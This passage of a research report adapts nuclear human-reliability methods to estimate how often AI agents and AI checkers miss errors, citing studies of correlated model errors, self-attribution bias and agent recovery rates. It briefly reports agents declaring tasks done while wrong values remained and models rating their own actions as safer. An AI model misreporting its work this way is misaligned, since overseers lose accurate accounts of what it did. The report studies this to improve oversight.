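For example, if P₂ = 0.01 and two sources of dependence are worth 0.05 and 0.1, the result is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.154, close to THERP's moderate level. A single source worth 1/7 gives exactly THERP's moderate equation, so the arithmetic is almost the same as THERP's. The difference is that the analyst must name each source of dependence and may drop one only with a reason. An analyst who can't tell how strong a source is must use the high value.

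The rule for complete dependence also applies well to software. Kichline and colleagues set the second failure's probability to 1 if both actions use the same procedure, a fault in that procedure probably caused the first failure, and there is no opportunity to recover in between. For example, if the agent's instructions wrongly tell it to apply every change to the account's oldest line, and the company gives the checker the same instructions, the checker will approve every resulting error, however capable it is, so it earns no credit for catching them.

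An intervening success can break the dependence, but only if it is relevant to the error. Kichline and colleagues give the example of restoring power, where a success in the plant may do nothing to correct a mistaken understanding in the control room. Similarly, if the agent correctly updates the customer's address after enabling roaming on the wrong line, that success gives it no reason to reconsider its choice of line.

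### Objections to the equations, and a first attempt to measure them

Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, show that THERP's equations conflict with the laws of probability. Under those laws, the chance that two failures both happen doesn't depend on which one the analyst considers first, but with THERP's equations it usually does. The two orders agree only if the dependence is zero or both failures have the same probability, as in the table, where the analyst has given both tasks a probability of 0.01.

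The equations can also produce impossible values. Herberger and Boring take a first event with a probability of 0.7 and a second with a probability of 0.04. The two events cannot occur together more often than the second occurs, so the probability of the second given the first is at most 0.04/0.7 = 0.057. Even THERP's equation for low dependence exceeds this limit, giving (1 + 19 × 0.04)/20 = 0.088. (Their comparison sets joint probabilities from THERP against conditional ones, but the conflict remains when both are conditional.) The limit applies only when both probabilities describe the same set of occasions, so it does not apply if N comes from planted errors and the analyst wants the miss rate for the agent's own errors.

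THERP also has no equation for negative dependence, where one failure makes the next less likely. For example, an operator who fails to start one pump may take more care with the next. Herberger and Boring propose equations that include negative dependence and keep the results within the possible range. If two failures each have a probability of 0.01, their equation for high dependence gives a probability of 0.505 for the second failure given the first, the same as THERP's. Their equations for intermediate and low dependence give 0.26 and 0.13, about twice THERP's 0.15 and 0.06.

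There is a more basic problem with the weights of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that they never had a documented basis. The handbook itself recommended revising them once data became available, and analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park estimate the weight from experiments instead. If q is the observed chance that the second action fails after the first has failed, then

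a = (q − N)/(1 − N)

The data come from student operators who raised a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. In one pair of actions, the first failed in 5 of 15 trials and the second also failed in 1 of those 5, so q is 0.2. With N = 0.001, the weight is 19.9%. Across eight pairs of actions, the weights range from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level.

These estimates are probably too high. Each rests on only one or two joint failures, and the table includes only pairs that failed together at least once. The choice of N matters even more. Yang and Park take 0.001 from another HRA method because every action in the experiment might already reflect earlier failures. But the students failed some actions a third of the time, and the formula treats nearly all of that as dependence. For one pair, they report a weight of 53%. Setting N to the students' overall failure rate on the second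 action, about one in three, lowers the weight to 30%. The true figure is probably between the two. Yang and Park call their analysis preliminary, and it is more useful as a method than as a source of new weights. An evaluator can run an agent and its checker thousands of times, which isn't possible with a reactor crew.

### A human and an AI looking for the same hazards

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) objects to judging an AI's safety by its accuracy alone. Radpour is responding to a laboratory-safety benchmark whose developers called current models unsafe to deploy because none identified more than 70% of hazards, and argues that such a model could still be useful as a second check alongside a human. If a human misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%, the two together miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%.

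That multiplication assumes zero dependence. THERP's other levels give larger figures:

| Dependence | AI's chance of missing what the human missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 30% | 6% |
| Low | 33.5% | 6.7% |
| Moderate | 40% | 8% |
| High | 65% | 13% |
| Complete | 100% | 20% |

Radpour expects little dependence because a language model doesn't get tired, develop tunnel vision in an emergency or grow used to bad practice after months of routine work. This is a fair point about lapses of attention, but a weaker one about hazards that are hard to recognise, such as a build-up of static electricity that neither the researcher nor the model thinks to ask about. Radpour calls correlated errors the most dangerous case, giving the example of people deferring to a wrong AI, but none of the worked scenarios includes correlation. Radpour's main point still holds if the human and AI together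 miss 13% of hazards, because the human alone would miss 20%. But the AI then reduces the miss rate by 7 percentage points instead of 14, and a laboratory that had relaxed its other precautions because it expected a 6% miss rate would miss more than twice as many hazards as it expected.

The example also shows why Herberger and Boring's objection matters in practice. If the AI looks first and the human second, moderate dependence gives 0.3 × (1 + 6 × 0.2)/7 = 9.4% instead of 8%, and high dependence gives 18% instead of 13%. An evaluator who can count how often both miss shouldn't have to choose between these figures.

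In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 code changes that had each introduced a bug into an open-source project. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the project accepted the change, and people found the other half later. AI agents then reviewed the original changes without being told that there was a bug to find. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs in its top five comments. Together, the human reviewers and this agent caught 82.1%, so both missed 17.9%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 14% (0.5 × 0.281).

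The agent missed 28.1% of all the bugs but 35.8% of those the human reviewers had missed. Yang and Park's formula gives a weight of (0.358 − 0.281)/(1 − 0.281), or about 11%, which is between THERP's low and moderate levels. With the agent first and the humans second, the same data give 27%, between moderate and high. Both results show some dependence, but far from complete dependence, and they are the best evidence here that an AI and a human can usefully catch errors the other misses.

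The true joint miss rate is probably higher, because the benchmark can't include bugs that nobody has found. The human reviewers also never saw this agent's comments, so the figures leave out any tendency to defer to it. Part of the dependence probably comes from bugs that a reviewer can't see from the change alone. Yang and colleagues found that agents were much less likely to catch these, and they cite earlier work showing that people struggle with them too.

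### Models that check other models

The same problem arises in N-version programming, where separate teams write the same program so that the other versions can outvote a fault in one. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 test by Knight and Leveson in which versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this partly to developers misreading ambiguous specifications in the same way.

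Language models have more in common than separate teams of programmers do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. A model was wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. The models were wrong about 32% of the time on average, and the mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of effectively independent votes:

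effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A majority vote of nine independent models with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

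If two models have the same error rate, the correlation between their errors equals THERP's weight a. Kohli's 0.39 is therefore between THERP's moderate (0.14) and high (0.5) dependence levels. At that correlation, when one model is wrong, another is wrong about 59% of the time, compared with 32% if their errors were independent. The items came from a dataset built to study human disagreement, and the panel included older models such as GPT-4o, so the exact figure may not apply to a newer model checking account changes. Two other datasets of the same general kind gave correlations of 0.35 and 0.33. The correlation seems higher in forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

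*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors correlate more strongly among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. Changing the type of checker may not reduce this correlation much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares general language models with cheaper models built specifically for grading and finds that the two tend to be wrong on the same cases, even with each vendor's more capable version.

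Newer agents show the same pattern when they review code. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), agents built on eight models looked for security flaws in 265 code changes. The agent using Grok 4.6 missed 58 of the flaws. If the other seven had each independently found only a quarter of the flaws, together they would have missed about 8 of those 58. In fact, 23 flaws went undetected by all eight agents. Some of these may simply be very hard to find, but the reviewers miss them whether the cause is difficulty or a shared blind spot.

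Running the same model again adds even less. *PROBE* (2026) describes agents that searched whole code repositories for bugs. Within a given type of bug, findings from different runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with the bugs the projects' maintainers had fixed. The model and humans seem to look in different places, which is encouraging for a human who works alongside the model but discouraging for a company that plans to have the model check itself.

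*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when one model writes code and another from the same family reviews it, the joint miss rate approaches that of either model alone, which would be complete dependence. The argument is theoretical, and the correlations that Kohli measured are much weaker, although most of Kohli's pairs came from different developers. The paper still usefully points out that a reviewer that has only the code can check whether the code is consistent with itself but not whether it does what the customer wanted. At the phone company, a checker therefore needs the customer's own words as well as the account.

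### Why an agent overlooks its own errors

An agent that reviews its own work shares everything with the one that made the error. It also seems to treat its own words more gently. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same wrong statement either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The blind spot is the proportion by which success falls when the error appears to be the model's own:

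blind spot = 1 − (success with own error / success with user's error)

On average, 14 openly available models that do not reason at length before answering recovered from errors in their own answers 64.5% less often than from the same errors in the user's message. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message would recover from only about 28 of them in its own answer. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was 41.4%. Because the errors were identical, a lack of knowledge can't explain the gap.

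Tsui traces the gap to training data. In the ordinary training sets examined, the typical example contains no phrases that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on", while data generated by reasoning models contains many. Adding "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. These findings suggest a simple remedy, and also that models trained to reason at length should have a smaller blind spot.

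But Tsui planted these errors, many of them trivial, such as a sum that was off by one. Tsui also tested errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When the models' own errors were presented as somebody else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A model's real errors tend to be the ones it finds difficult, so attributing them to another speaker doesn't help much.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate an action as safer and more correct when they believe they took it than when it isn't attributed to anyone. The effect is strongest for actions the model has just generated, which is when an agent would normally check its work.

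Errors that stay in the conversation can also cause new ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then supplied one word per turn and asked for a running total. They altered the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and scored each turn by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, so that an old mistake did not by itself count against the next answer. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of past errors rose. Even very large models, which were nearly perfect after an error-free history, got worse after a faulty one.

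That would be a serious form of dependence, since an agent would become less reliable just when it had something to fix. But Sinha and colleagues found that the newer Qwen3 models, with reasoning switched on, stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because the models' reasoning did not refer back to those answers. They therefore avoided repeating old errors without reviewing them, and an agent that ignores its past errors will not undo them.

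Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total at every turn, but this did not solve the problem. The Gemma models improved at first and then ran out of room for text, while the Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check itself. Showing a model only its most recent turns did help, but that works for a running total because the latest answer contains everything the model needs. An agent that has changed a customer's account needs a record of what it changed, which its most recent turns may not include.

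### When removing an error from the history makes repair harder

If old errors mislead an agent, a developer might want to delete them from its history. Many systems already shorten or tidy an agent's history when it gets long, or hand it to another agent. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the history looks clean but the error's effect remains.

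In their main experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues had an agent fill in a plan by looking up the right value for each slot, such as a meal or a venue. They took 319 saved situations in which an agent had entered a wrong value and the system had confirmed it. Keeping the plan unchanged and varying only the history, they had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there, then measured how many of the next few unfinished or wrong slots ended up with the right value.

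| What the history showed | Slots filled correctly |
|---|---|
| The original error, unedited | 50% |
| The original error, plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The original error, plus a note that identified it and gave the correct value | 66% |
| The correct value, as if the agent had entered it | 44% |

The false entry did harm even though it contains the correct value, as the truthful note does. A model that just copied what it saw would have benefited from either. One explanation is that the model uses the history as a list of what remains to be done and doesn't return to a slot that appears finished. This doesn't account for the loss from the other slots, which was larger than the loss from the falsified one, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for it.

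The 15-point gain from the truthful note is not evidence that an agent will repair an error once something alerts it. Writing that note requires knowing the right answer, and in a separate experiment, a note that identified the error without giving the correct value had no clear effect.

In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues stopped an agent just after it had changed a database in a set of simulated everyday apps. They either kept or removed the change, and separately made the history show success or failure. With the change missing, models finished 28% of tasks if the history showed success and 45% if it showed failure. With the change in place, they finished 49% if the history showed success and 38% if it showed failure. For six of the eight models, the effect of the history depended on the true state of the database in this way, at the strict confidence level the researchers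 had set.

False reports of failure caused a problem of their own. Where the original step had added a database entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. On a billing system, that could mean charging a customer twice. (The failure message stated outright that no data had changed, while the success message was less explicit, so the wording may account for some of the difference.)

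Pakhomov and colleagues chose these situations and edited single messages, so their results don't show how often real history-management software causes such harm. But the mismatch can arise without editing. In the runs that supplied their first experiment, agents declared the task done 1,074 times, and in 393 of those the plan contained a wrong value that the system had confirmed.

The phone company's summary could dangerously read "roaming enabled for the customer's trip" when roaming is active on the wrong line. An agent that takes over from that summary doesn't see the line number, which may be its only clue to the error. If the company reverses the change first, the history can safely omit it because nothing is left to repair. Otherwise, the summary should keep the line number and the exact change. The company can test its own software as Pakhomov and colleagues did, by restoring a saved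 account that contains an error, running the agent with either the full history or the summary, and comparing how often it fixes the account in each case.

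## Where recovery credit went wrong in human reliability analysis

Nuclear risk analysts have sometimes given operators recovery credit that turned out to be undeserved. Some of these mistakes came from how analysts applied the rules. Others would be hard to avoid under any rules, and an evaluator who borrows the method for AI agents will face them too.

### Misunderstandings that survive new evidence

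At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have. The valve stuck open when the pressure fell, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

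The leak continued for more than two hours:

- Within about five minutes, the operators cut back the emergency water that pumps had started injecting automatically, because a gauge suggested that the reactor had too much water.
- After about 15 minutes, a safety disc burst on the tank that was collecting the escaping water.
- The pipe beyond the valve was hot, but the operators put this down to a small leak that they had known about before the accident.
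- A manager joined them within the first hour and did not identify the open valve either.
- After about 2 hours and 20 minutes, a supervisor from the next shift had them close a backup valve, which stopped the leak.

By then the water had fallen below the top of the reactor core, and about half of the core melted.

An analyst could easily have given this crew too much credit. Treating the hot pipe, the burst disc, the falling pressure and the manager's arrival as four independent opportunities to notice the leak, each with a 10% risk of being missed, would have put the probability of missing all four at 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. But the opportunities were not independent, because the operators interpreted what they saw in the light of one mistaken belief. Xing and colleagues now warn users of IDHEAS-ECA that no two opportunities to correct an error are truly independent. The incoming supervisor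 did find the leak, which supports both EPRI's practice of giving credit for a shift change and its condition that the change must come early enough to help.

After the accident, the industry adopted symptom-based procedures, which let operators respond to readings such as pressure and water level without first working out what has gone wrong. EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010) argues that a crew is now unlikely to misunderstand the plant's condition throughout an accident, because the procedures give it repeated chances to reassess and most accidents develop slowly. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, think such a lasting misunderstanding would almost certainly require a hidden fault in something the crew relies on, for example false instrument readings,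 serious errors in the procedures or a training simulator that behaves differently from the plant.

In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra describe a scenario from an international study that compared the predictions of human reliability analysis with what crews did in a simulator. Ten crews lost the normal water supply to three steam generators. Once the level in the steam generators fell to 12%, the crews were supposed to start "bleed and feed", which cools the reactor by injecting water and releasing it through relief valves. But two of the three level indicators had failed and kept reading slightly above 12% even when the steam generators were empty, so a crew that followed the procedure literally would never have started. A damaged pump that was still running also gave the crews a reason to keep trying to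 restore the normal supply. Seven of the ten crews failed to start bleed and feed before the steam generators ran dry.

Symptom-based procedures protect a crew from a wrong diagnosis, but they depend on correct readings. Fourteen teams of analysts in the study received a description of the scenario and the procedures. Most did not identify the misleading readings as a main cause of failure, and they predicted failure probabilities far below 7 in 10.

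EPRI's rules can also make it too easy to conclude that a crew's misunderstanding has ended. They treat two failures as independent if the actions serve different safety functions, occur at different times and have a successful action between them. EPRI reasons that the success shows the crew correctly understands the plant's condition again. The NRC's dependence guidance is more cautious, because a crew can succeed at one task while still misunderstanding another.

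The success message that the phone company's agent receives has the same weakness as the light at Three Mile Island, because it confirms the command but not the result the customer wanted.

### Different analysts, different credit

Recovery credit has also varied with the analyst. Estimates for similar actions have differed greatly between plants, and Presley and colleagues link this to the vague original instructions for EPRI's cause-based method. The instructions gave no worked examples and did not explain how to choose a level of dependence, so analysts had to make up their own rules.

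A made-up case shows how much they could differ. Suppose a crew makes an error with a probability of 0.01, and the staff of an emergency response facility might catch it. The cue appears at 5 minutes and the facility opens at 60. Corrective action stops helping at 100 minutes, and the staff need 5 minutes to think and 10 to act. Considered alone, the staff have a 0.01 chance of missing the error.

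- The first analyst counts the time for recovery from the cue, which gives 100 − 5 − 5 − 10 = 80 minutes. In EPRI's bands this earns full independence, and the estimate falls to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.
- The second counts from the opening of the facility, which gives 100 − 60 − 5 − 10 = 25 minutes. This means moderate dependence and a 0.15 chance of missing the error, for an estimate of 0.0015.
- The third doubts that this accident would cause the facility to open at all, gives no credit and leaves the estimate at 0.01.

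The highest estimate is 100 times the lowest, although the analysts agree on the error probability and on how long everything takes.

EPRI's 2014 decision trees would settle most of this disagreement because they specify when analysts can credit the emergency facility and when its time for recovery starts. Analysts who follow them should get 0.0015 if the plant's emergency plan requires the facility to open and 0.01 if it doesn't.

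This makes the estimates more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. EPRI intended to formalise what analysts already did, so it kept the old time bands and THERP's equations. Presley and colleagues say that users received the guidance well and had applied it in at least three analyses by 2016. They don't report testing whether separate analysts now reach the same answer, or whether the answers match what crews do.

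The choice of method adds variation. The NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) responds to frequent criticisms that HRA practitioners treat human performance inconsistently and that methods with different assumptions can produce different results. Xing and colleagues counted about fifty methods worldwide. The NRC's commissioners asked for either a single model or guidance on which to use. According to Chang (2024) in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, one aim was to reduce the variation between analysts and between methods.

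The resulting method, IDHEAS-ECA, may not have helped much with recovery. It gives no reference values for the recovery factor R, so two analysts could agree that recovery is feasible and still choose different values, one using 2 and the other 10.

Evaluators of AI agents could disagree in the same way even if they read the same logs. If the agent reverses a roaming change after the customer complains, one evaluator might count this as noticing the error and another might not. The company should settle such questions before the test and have two people score the same sample of runs, so it knows how much of any difference between agents comes from the scoring.

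### Joint probabilities too small to believe

Multiplying credit for several recoveries quickly produces tiny numbers. If operators have three chances to prevent an accident and fail at each with a probability of 0.001, treating the failures as independent gives 0.001³, or 1 in a billion. No plant has run long enough to test that figure, which also leaves out rare events that could defeat all three actions at once.

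Presley and colleagues trace the usual remedy, a minimum joint probability for human failures, to the NRC's 2005 guide. The NRC suggested that the probability of all the human failures in an accident sequence occurring together should not normally fall below about 1 in 100,000, because analysts can rarely rule out shared causes that their models omit, such as a heart attack. The minimum also helps keep serious accidents in the results. PRA software discards combinations of events whose probability falls below a cut-off, so an analyst who wrongly assumed the failures were independent could cause a dangerous sequence to be dropped.

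The NRC allowed joint probabilities below its minimum if the analyst could justify them. Presley and colleagues think it may have meant the minimum mainly as a prompt to look again for missed dependence, but many users treated it as an absolute limit. Practice varied widely among the six utilities that replied to EPRI's survey for its 2010 report. Three applied no minimum to joint probabilities. The others used minimums between 0.0000005 and 0.00001, often depending on how much time the crew would have. One of them had different rules at two of its plants.

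A fixed minimum can count a shared cause more than once. Presley and colleagues give an example with two cut sets that differ only in the last human failure:

initiating event × failure 1 × failure 2 × failure 3

initiating event × failure 1 × failure 2 × failure 4

Suppose the joint probability of the three human failures is below the minimum in both cut sets, so the analyst raises it to 0.00001 in each. The software adds the cut sets, which gives 0.00002 times the frequency of the initiating event. But if the minimum stands for one cause, such as a heart attack with a probability of 0.00001, the same heart attack would produce both combinations of failures, and the correct total is 0.00001 times the frequency. If the initiating event happened once every ten years, the model would show 2 accidents per million years instead of 1. With 50 such combinations, it would overstate the risk from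 the heart attack fiftyfold.

The minimum can also hide differences between scenarios. Suppose a crew has three chances to act in one scenario and five in another, and fails at each with a probability of 0.01. If the failures are independent, the probabilities of failing at every chance are 1 in a million and 1 in 10 billion. The minimum raises both to 1 in 100,000. A plant that had paid to add the two extra chances would see no benefit in its risk estimate, and managers planning the crew's training couldn't tell which scenario needed more practice.

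EPRI adds that a minimum doesn't help a plant reduce its risk, because it stands for causes nobody has identified. According to EPRI, the minimum still turned some NRC inspection findings that would otherwise have counted as very low risk into "white" findings, the next level up. This was a particular problem for events during reactor shutdowns, when safety often depends on what operators do.

EPRI first proposed varying the minimum with the degree of dependence, using 0.00001 for low dependence, 0.000001 for very low dependence and no minimum for independent failures. Dependence counts as very low only if the second action has an alarm, clear procedures, an independent crew member watching for the need to act, and enough time for it to become obvious that the first response failed. Without the alarm, dependence counts as low. This preserves some of the difference between well-protected and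 poorly protected scenarios, although EPRI chose the values by judgment.

Presley and colleagues prefer to leave the minimum out of the main model and use it to test a decision. The analyst assesses dependence and calculates the risk as usual, then recalculates with a minimum probability of 0.00001 or 0.000001 for every combination of human failures. If the result still meets the criteria for the decision, the analysis can stop. If it doesn't, the analyst finds the scenarios responsible and describes in detail what would prevent a shared cause from producing all the failures in each one. They acknowledge that neither number has a particular technical basis. That matters less in a test than in the main model, because the number can prompt further analysis but doesn't decide the outcome.

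The phone company could create the same problem by adding more checks. Suppose it has three, each of which misses 10% of the agent's wrong changes. If their misses are independent, 0.01 × 0.1³ = 0.00001 of all changes will be wrong and go uncaught, or one every ten months. Now suppose all three checks use the same copy of the account data, which is out of date for one hour a month. About 1 in 720 changes falls in that hour, and none of the checks can catch an error made then. This adds 0.01/720, or about 0.000014, which more than doubles the number of uncaught errors. The company can measure this shared cause and remove it, which is better than applying an arbitrary minimum. It could still use a minimum to test whether its decision would hold if the checks shared a cause of failure that nobody has thought of.

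### Base rates that already include checking

An analyst can also give credit for a check that the error data already reflect. Suppose people get a task wrong 1% of the time and a colleague catches 80% of their errors. A study that counts only the errors left after the colleague's check will report an error rate of 0.2%. If an analyst mistakes this for the rate before the check and divides it by an R of 5 for the colleague, the estimate becomes 0.04%, which is five times too low.

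Analysts using IDHEAS-ECA can count the same checking twice, because the method's base rates already reflect some of it. When conditions are good, the method starts from the lowest error probability that Xing and colleagues think a crew with peer checking and supervision can achieve. They therefore advise analysts to consider a separate recovery factor only when something specific in how people work, beyond ordinary checking, prompts them to recover from errors.

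The method raises the error probability when checks are missing. Chang lists three conditions that call for this: a lack of backup or cross-checking among the staff, no practice of self- or cross-verification, and missing or ineffective peer checking or supervision. These overlap so much that analysts struggle to tell which apply. Chang also writes that the guidance doesn't make clear which recoveries the method already includes. For example, a crew in a slowly developing event may have hours to notice an error, but an analyst can't be sure whether the base rate allows for that.

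The underlying data make this hard to resolve. Some of the lowest error rates in IDHEAS-DATA come from event reports from German nuclear plants, where workers selected the wrong control on a panel 7 times in 8,058. Xing and colleagues caution that workers may have corrected some errors before anyone reported them. If, for example, workers chose the wrong control 14 times and corrected half of those errors on the spot, the raw error rate would be twice the reported one, and the reported rate would already include the credit for recovery.

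The phone company would have the same problem if it estimated the agent's raw error rate from customer complaints, because customers seldom complain about errors the agent has already fixed. The company needs a record of every wrong change, including those the agent reversed. Without one, it should treat the complaint rate as a residual error rate and give no further credit for self-correction.

### Wrong actions and missing data

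HRA analysts distinguish errors of omission, where someone fails to do something, from errors of commission, where someone does the wrong thing. PRAs mostly leave out errors of commission. Presley and colleagues explain that analysts build accident sequences on the assumption that operators trust and follow their procedures. Analysts typically add an error of commission only for a compelling reason, such as a fire that makes instruments give false readings. Yet one of the most damaging actions at Three Mile Island was an error of commission, when the operators cut back the emergency water.

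This gap is a bigger problem for agents than for reactor crews. When the phone company's agent enables roaming on the wrong line, that is an error of commission, as are most cases where an agent changes the wrong record. An evaluator can't assume that recovery values designed for forgotten steps apply to wrong actions.

Simulator data give some idea of the difference. Kim, Park and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating Recovery Failure Probabilities in Off-normal Situations from Full-Scope Simulator Data*, studied 223 training sessions in which working operators dealt with abnormal events and emergencies. They found 140 errors and recorded whether anyone corrected each one. A recovery counted as self-review if the person who made the error started the correction, and as a peer check if a colleague did.

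| Type of error | Number | Self-review | Peer check | Not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 82 | 2 (2%) | 26 (32%) | 54 (66%) |
| Commission | 58 | 13 (22%) | 6 (10%) | 39 (67%) |

The crews recovered from about a third of their omissions and about a third of their wrong actions. Operators almost never noticed their own omissions, probably because a forgotten step leaves nothing to look at. They corrected over a fifth of their own wrong actions, while colleagues caught only a tenth. This is mildly encouraging for an agent that works alone, but at the same rate it would still leave more than three-quarters of its wrong actions uncorrected.

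Overall, the crews corrected 47 of the 140 errors, for an R of about 1.5. EPRI's fixed multiplier of 0.5 for a single source of recovery gives more credit than that. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Kim and colleagues had no data on shift changes or technical support centres, which might have caught more errors later. But it suggests that analysts should be cautious about giving a crew large credit for recovery in the first few minutes after an error.

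Procedures prompted 23 of the 47 recoveries, while an indicator or alarm prompted only 5. The other 19 had less clear sources, including immediate self-correction and colleagues who were watching. Most recoveries came quickly. The curve Kim and colleagues fitted to the recovery times has a median of about one minute, although a few slow cases pulled the average up to three and a half minutes. Analysts who credit recovery hours after an error are therefore relying on something that was hardly observed in these sessions.

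The results for particular tasks come from few cases, but they fit the earlier evidence about misunderstanding. Crews recovered from all three failures to check an alarm or indicator, probably because the signal stayed visible. They recovered from none of the seven failures to enter a procedure step or move to another step or procedure. They corrected two of eight wrong diagnoses, and both times the person who had made the diagnosis corrected it. EPRI's table would have given more credit to colleagues here, but eight cases are too few to show that the table is wrong.

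Kim and colleagues note that few empirical studies had estimated how often recovery fails, and the NRC's own collection doesn't fill the gap. IDHEAS-DATA includes a table for error recovery, but Xing and colleagues designed it to hold narratives of events and not systematic measurements of how reliable recovery is. They give two reasons: event reports often lack the necessary detail, and the NRC did not yet have a mature model for crediting recovery. (Their report is a draft, and the NRC's *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025) has since replaced it.)

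The sample entry in the draft describes a plant where workers closed three valves in an emergency cooling system for a leak test and left them closed. They had also disconnected the power. The test procedure didn't tell them to restore the system, but operators found the problem the next day while following a different procedure. Xing and colleagues see no dependence between the error and its recovery, because a day had passed and different people probably made the check.

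The entry also contains a recovery rate of 0.7, from a study of 17 human failures. Scheduled tests revealed 9 of them, staff found 3 by chance, and 5 came to light only when the plant needed the equipment. The rate is 12/17, so it apparently includes the three found by chance. The rate for scheduled tests alone is 9/17, or about 0.53. An evaluator should also separate agent errors caught by planned checks from those found by chance, because a company can't rely on a clerk happening to open the right account.

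In benchmark studies, the NRC and others compared HRA predictions with how crews performed in simulators. IDHEAS-DATA uses two entries from these studies as examples, and neither measures how often crews noticed and corrected their own errors. The entry from the international study, in which seven of ten crews failed to start bleed and feed, shows that analysts can badly underestimate the chance of failure when the cues mislead a crew. The entry from the US study gives response times for four crews that lost two sources of cooling at once. All four stopped the reactor's coolant pumps, but the entry records no time for any of them starting the backup pump that the scenario required.

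In October 2024, the NRC still lacked guidance for estimating the likelihood of recovery. Chang describes that guidance as in progress or planned, along with a desktop guide to explain which checks the method already counts. Outside the NRC, Heo, Ahn and colleagues similarly argue in *Characterization of Recovery Human Action Mechanisms in Nuclear Power Plants* that existing methods don't specifically consider recoveries as they happen in real plants.

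### Which problems better practice can solve

Most of these problems lie in how analysts apply recovery credit. Shared decision trees can reduce disagreement, and recording errors before anyone corrects them can prevent double counting. Analysts can include errors of commission if they are willing to look for them. The lack of data is also a practical problem, but a less serious one for agents, which are much easier to test repeatedly than reactor crews.

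Shared misunderstanding is a problem with the idea of recovery credit itself. An analyst gives credit for foreseeable opportunities to notice an error, but the belief that caused the error may also shape how people interpret those opportunities. More data can show how often this happened under tested conditions, but not how often it will happen when an indicator fails in an untested way. A minimum probability is only a guess at that second figure. At the phone company, the most valuable additional check is therefore one that uses different information, such as asking the customer which line they will be taking abroad.

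## How often AI agents correct their own errors

In 2026, six research groups published measurements of what AI agents do after an error, with recovery rates ranging from under 1% to 66%. An evaluator needs to know which errors a rate covers and what the researchers counted as recovery before using it in the formula for the residual error rate, p(1 − dc).

Some of the errors are natural, made by an agent while attempting a task, and others are injected by the researchers, for example by discarding a server's reply. Natural errors are the better guide to how an agent will behave once deployed.

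### Slips that agents correct within a few steps

Duan and colleagues studied natural errors in records of complete runs, in which nobody stopped the agent or told it that something was wrong. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 records, 986 of work in desktop applications and browsers and 273 of work on websites. Two language models separately marked each error and whether the agent recovered from it, and three researchers then checked every annotation.

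The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors, or 54.8% of those on desktop tasks and 32.8% of those on web tasks.

| Model | Tasks | Runs | Errors | Recovered | Errors left per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 304 | 588 | 268 (45.6%) | 105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 339 | 343 | 226 (65.9%) | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 343 | 271 | 165 (60.9%) | 31 |
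| GPT-5 | Web | 273 | 201 | 66 (32.8%) | 49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from a larger share of its errors than Kimi K2.5 did, but Kimi K2.5 made fewer errors and failed to recover from slightly fewer. The difference in unrecovered errors is small and might not hold on other tasks, but a company that chose between the two models on recovery rate alone would have picked the one with more unrecovered errors.

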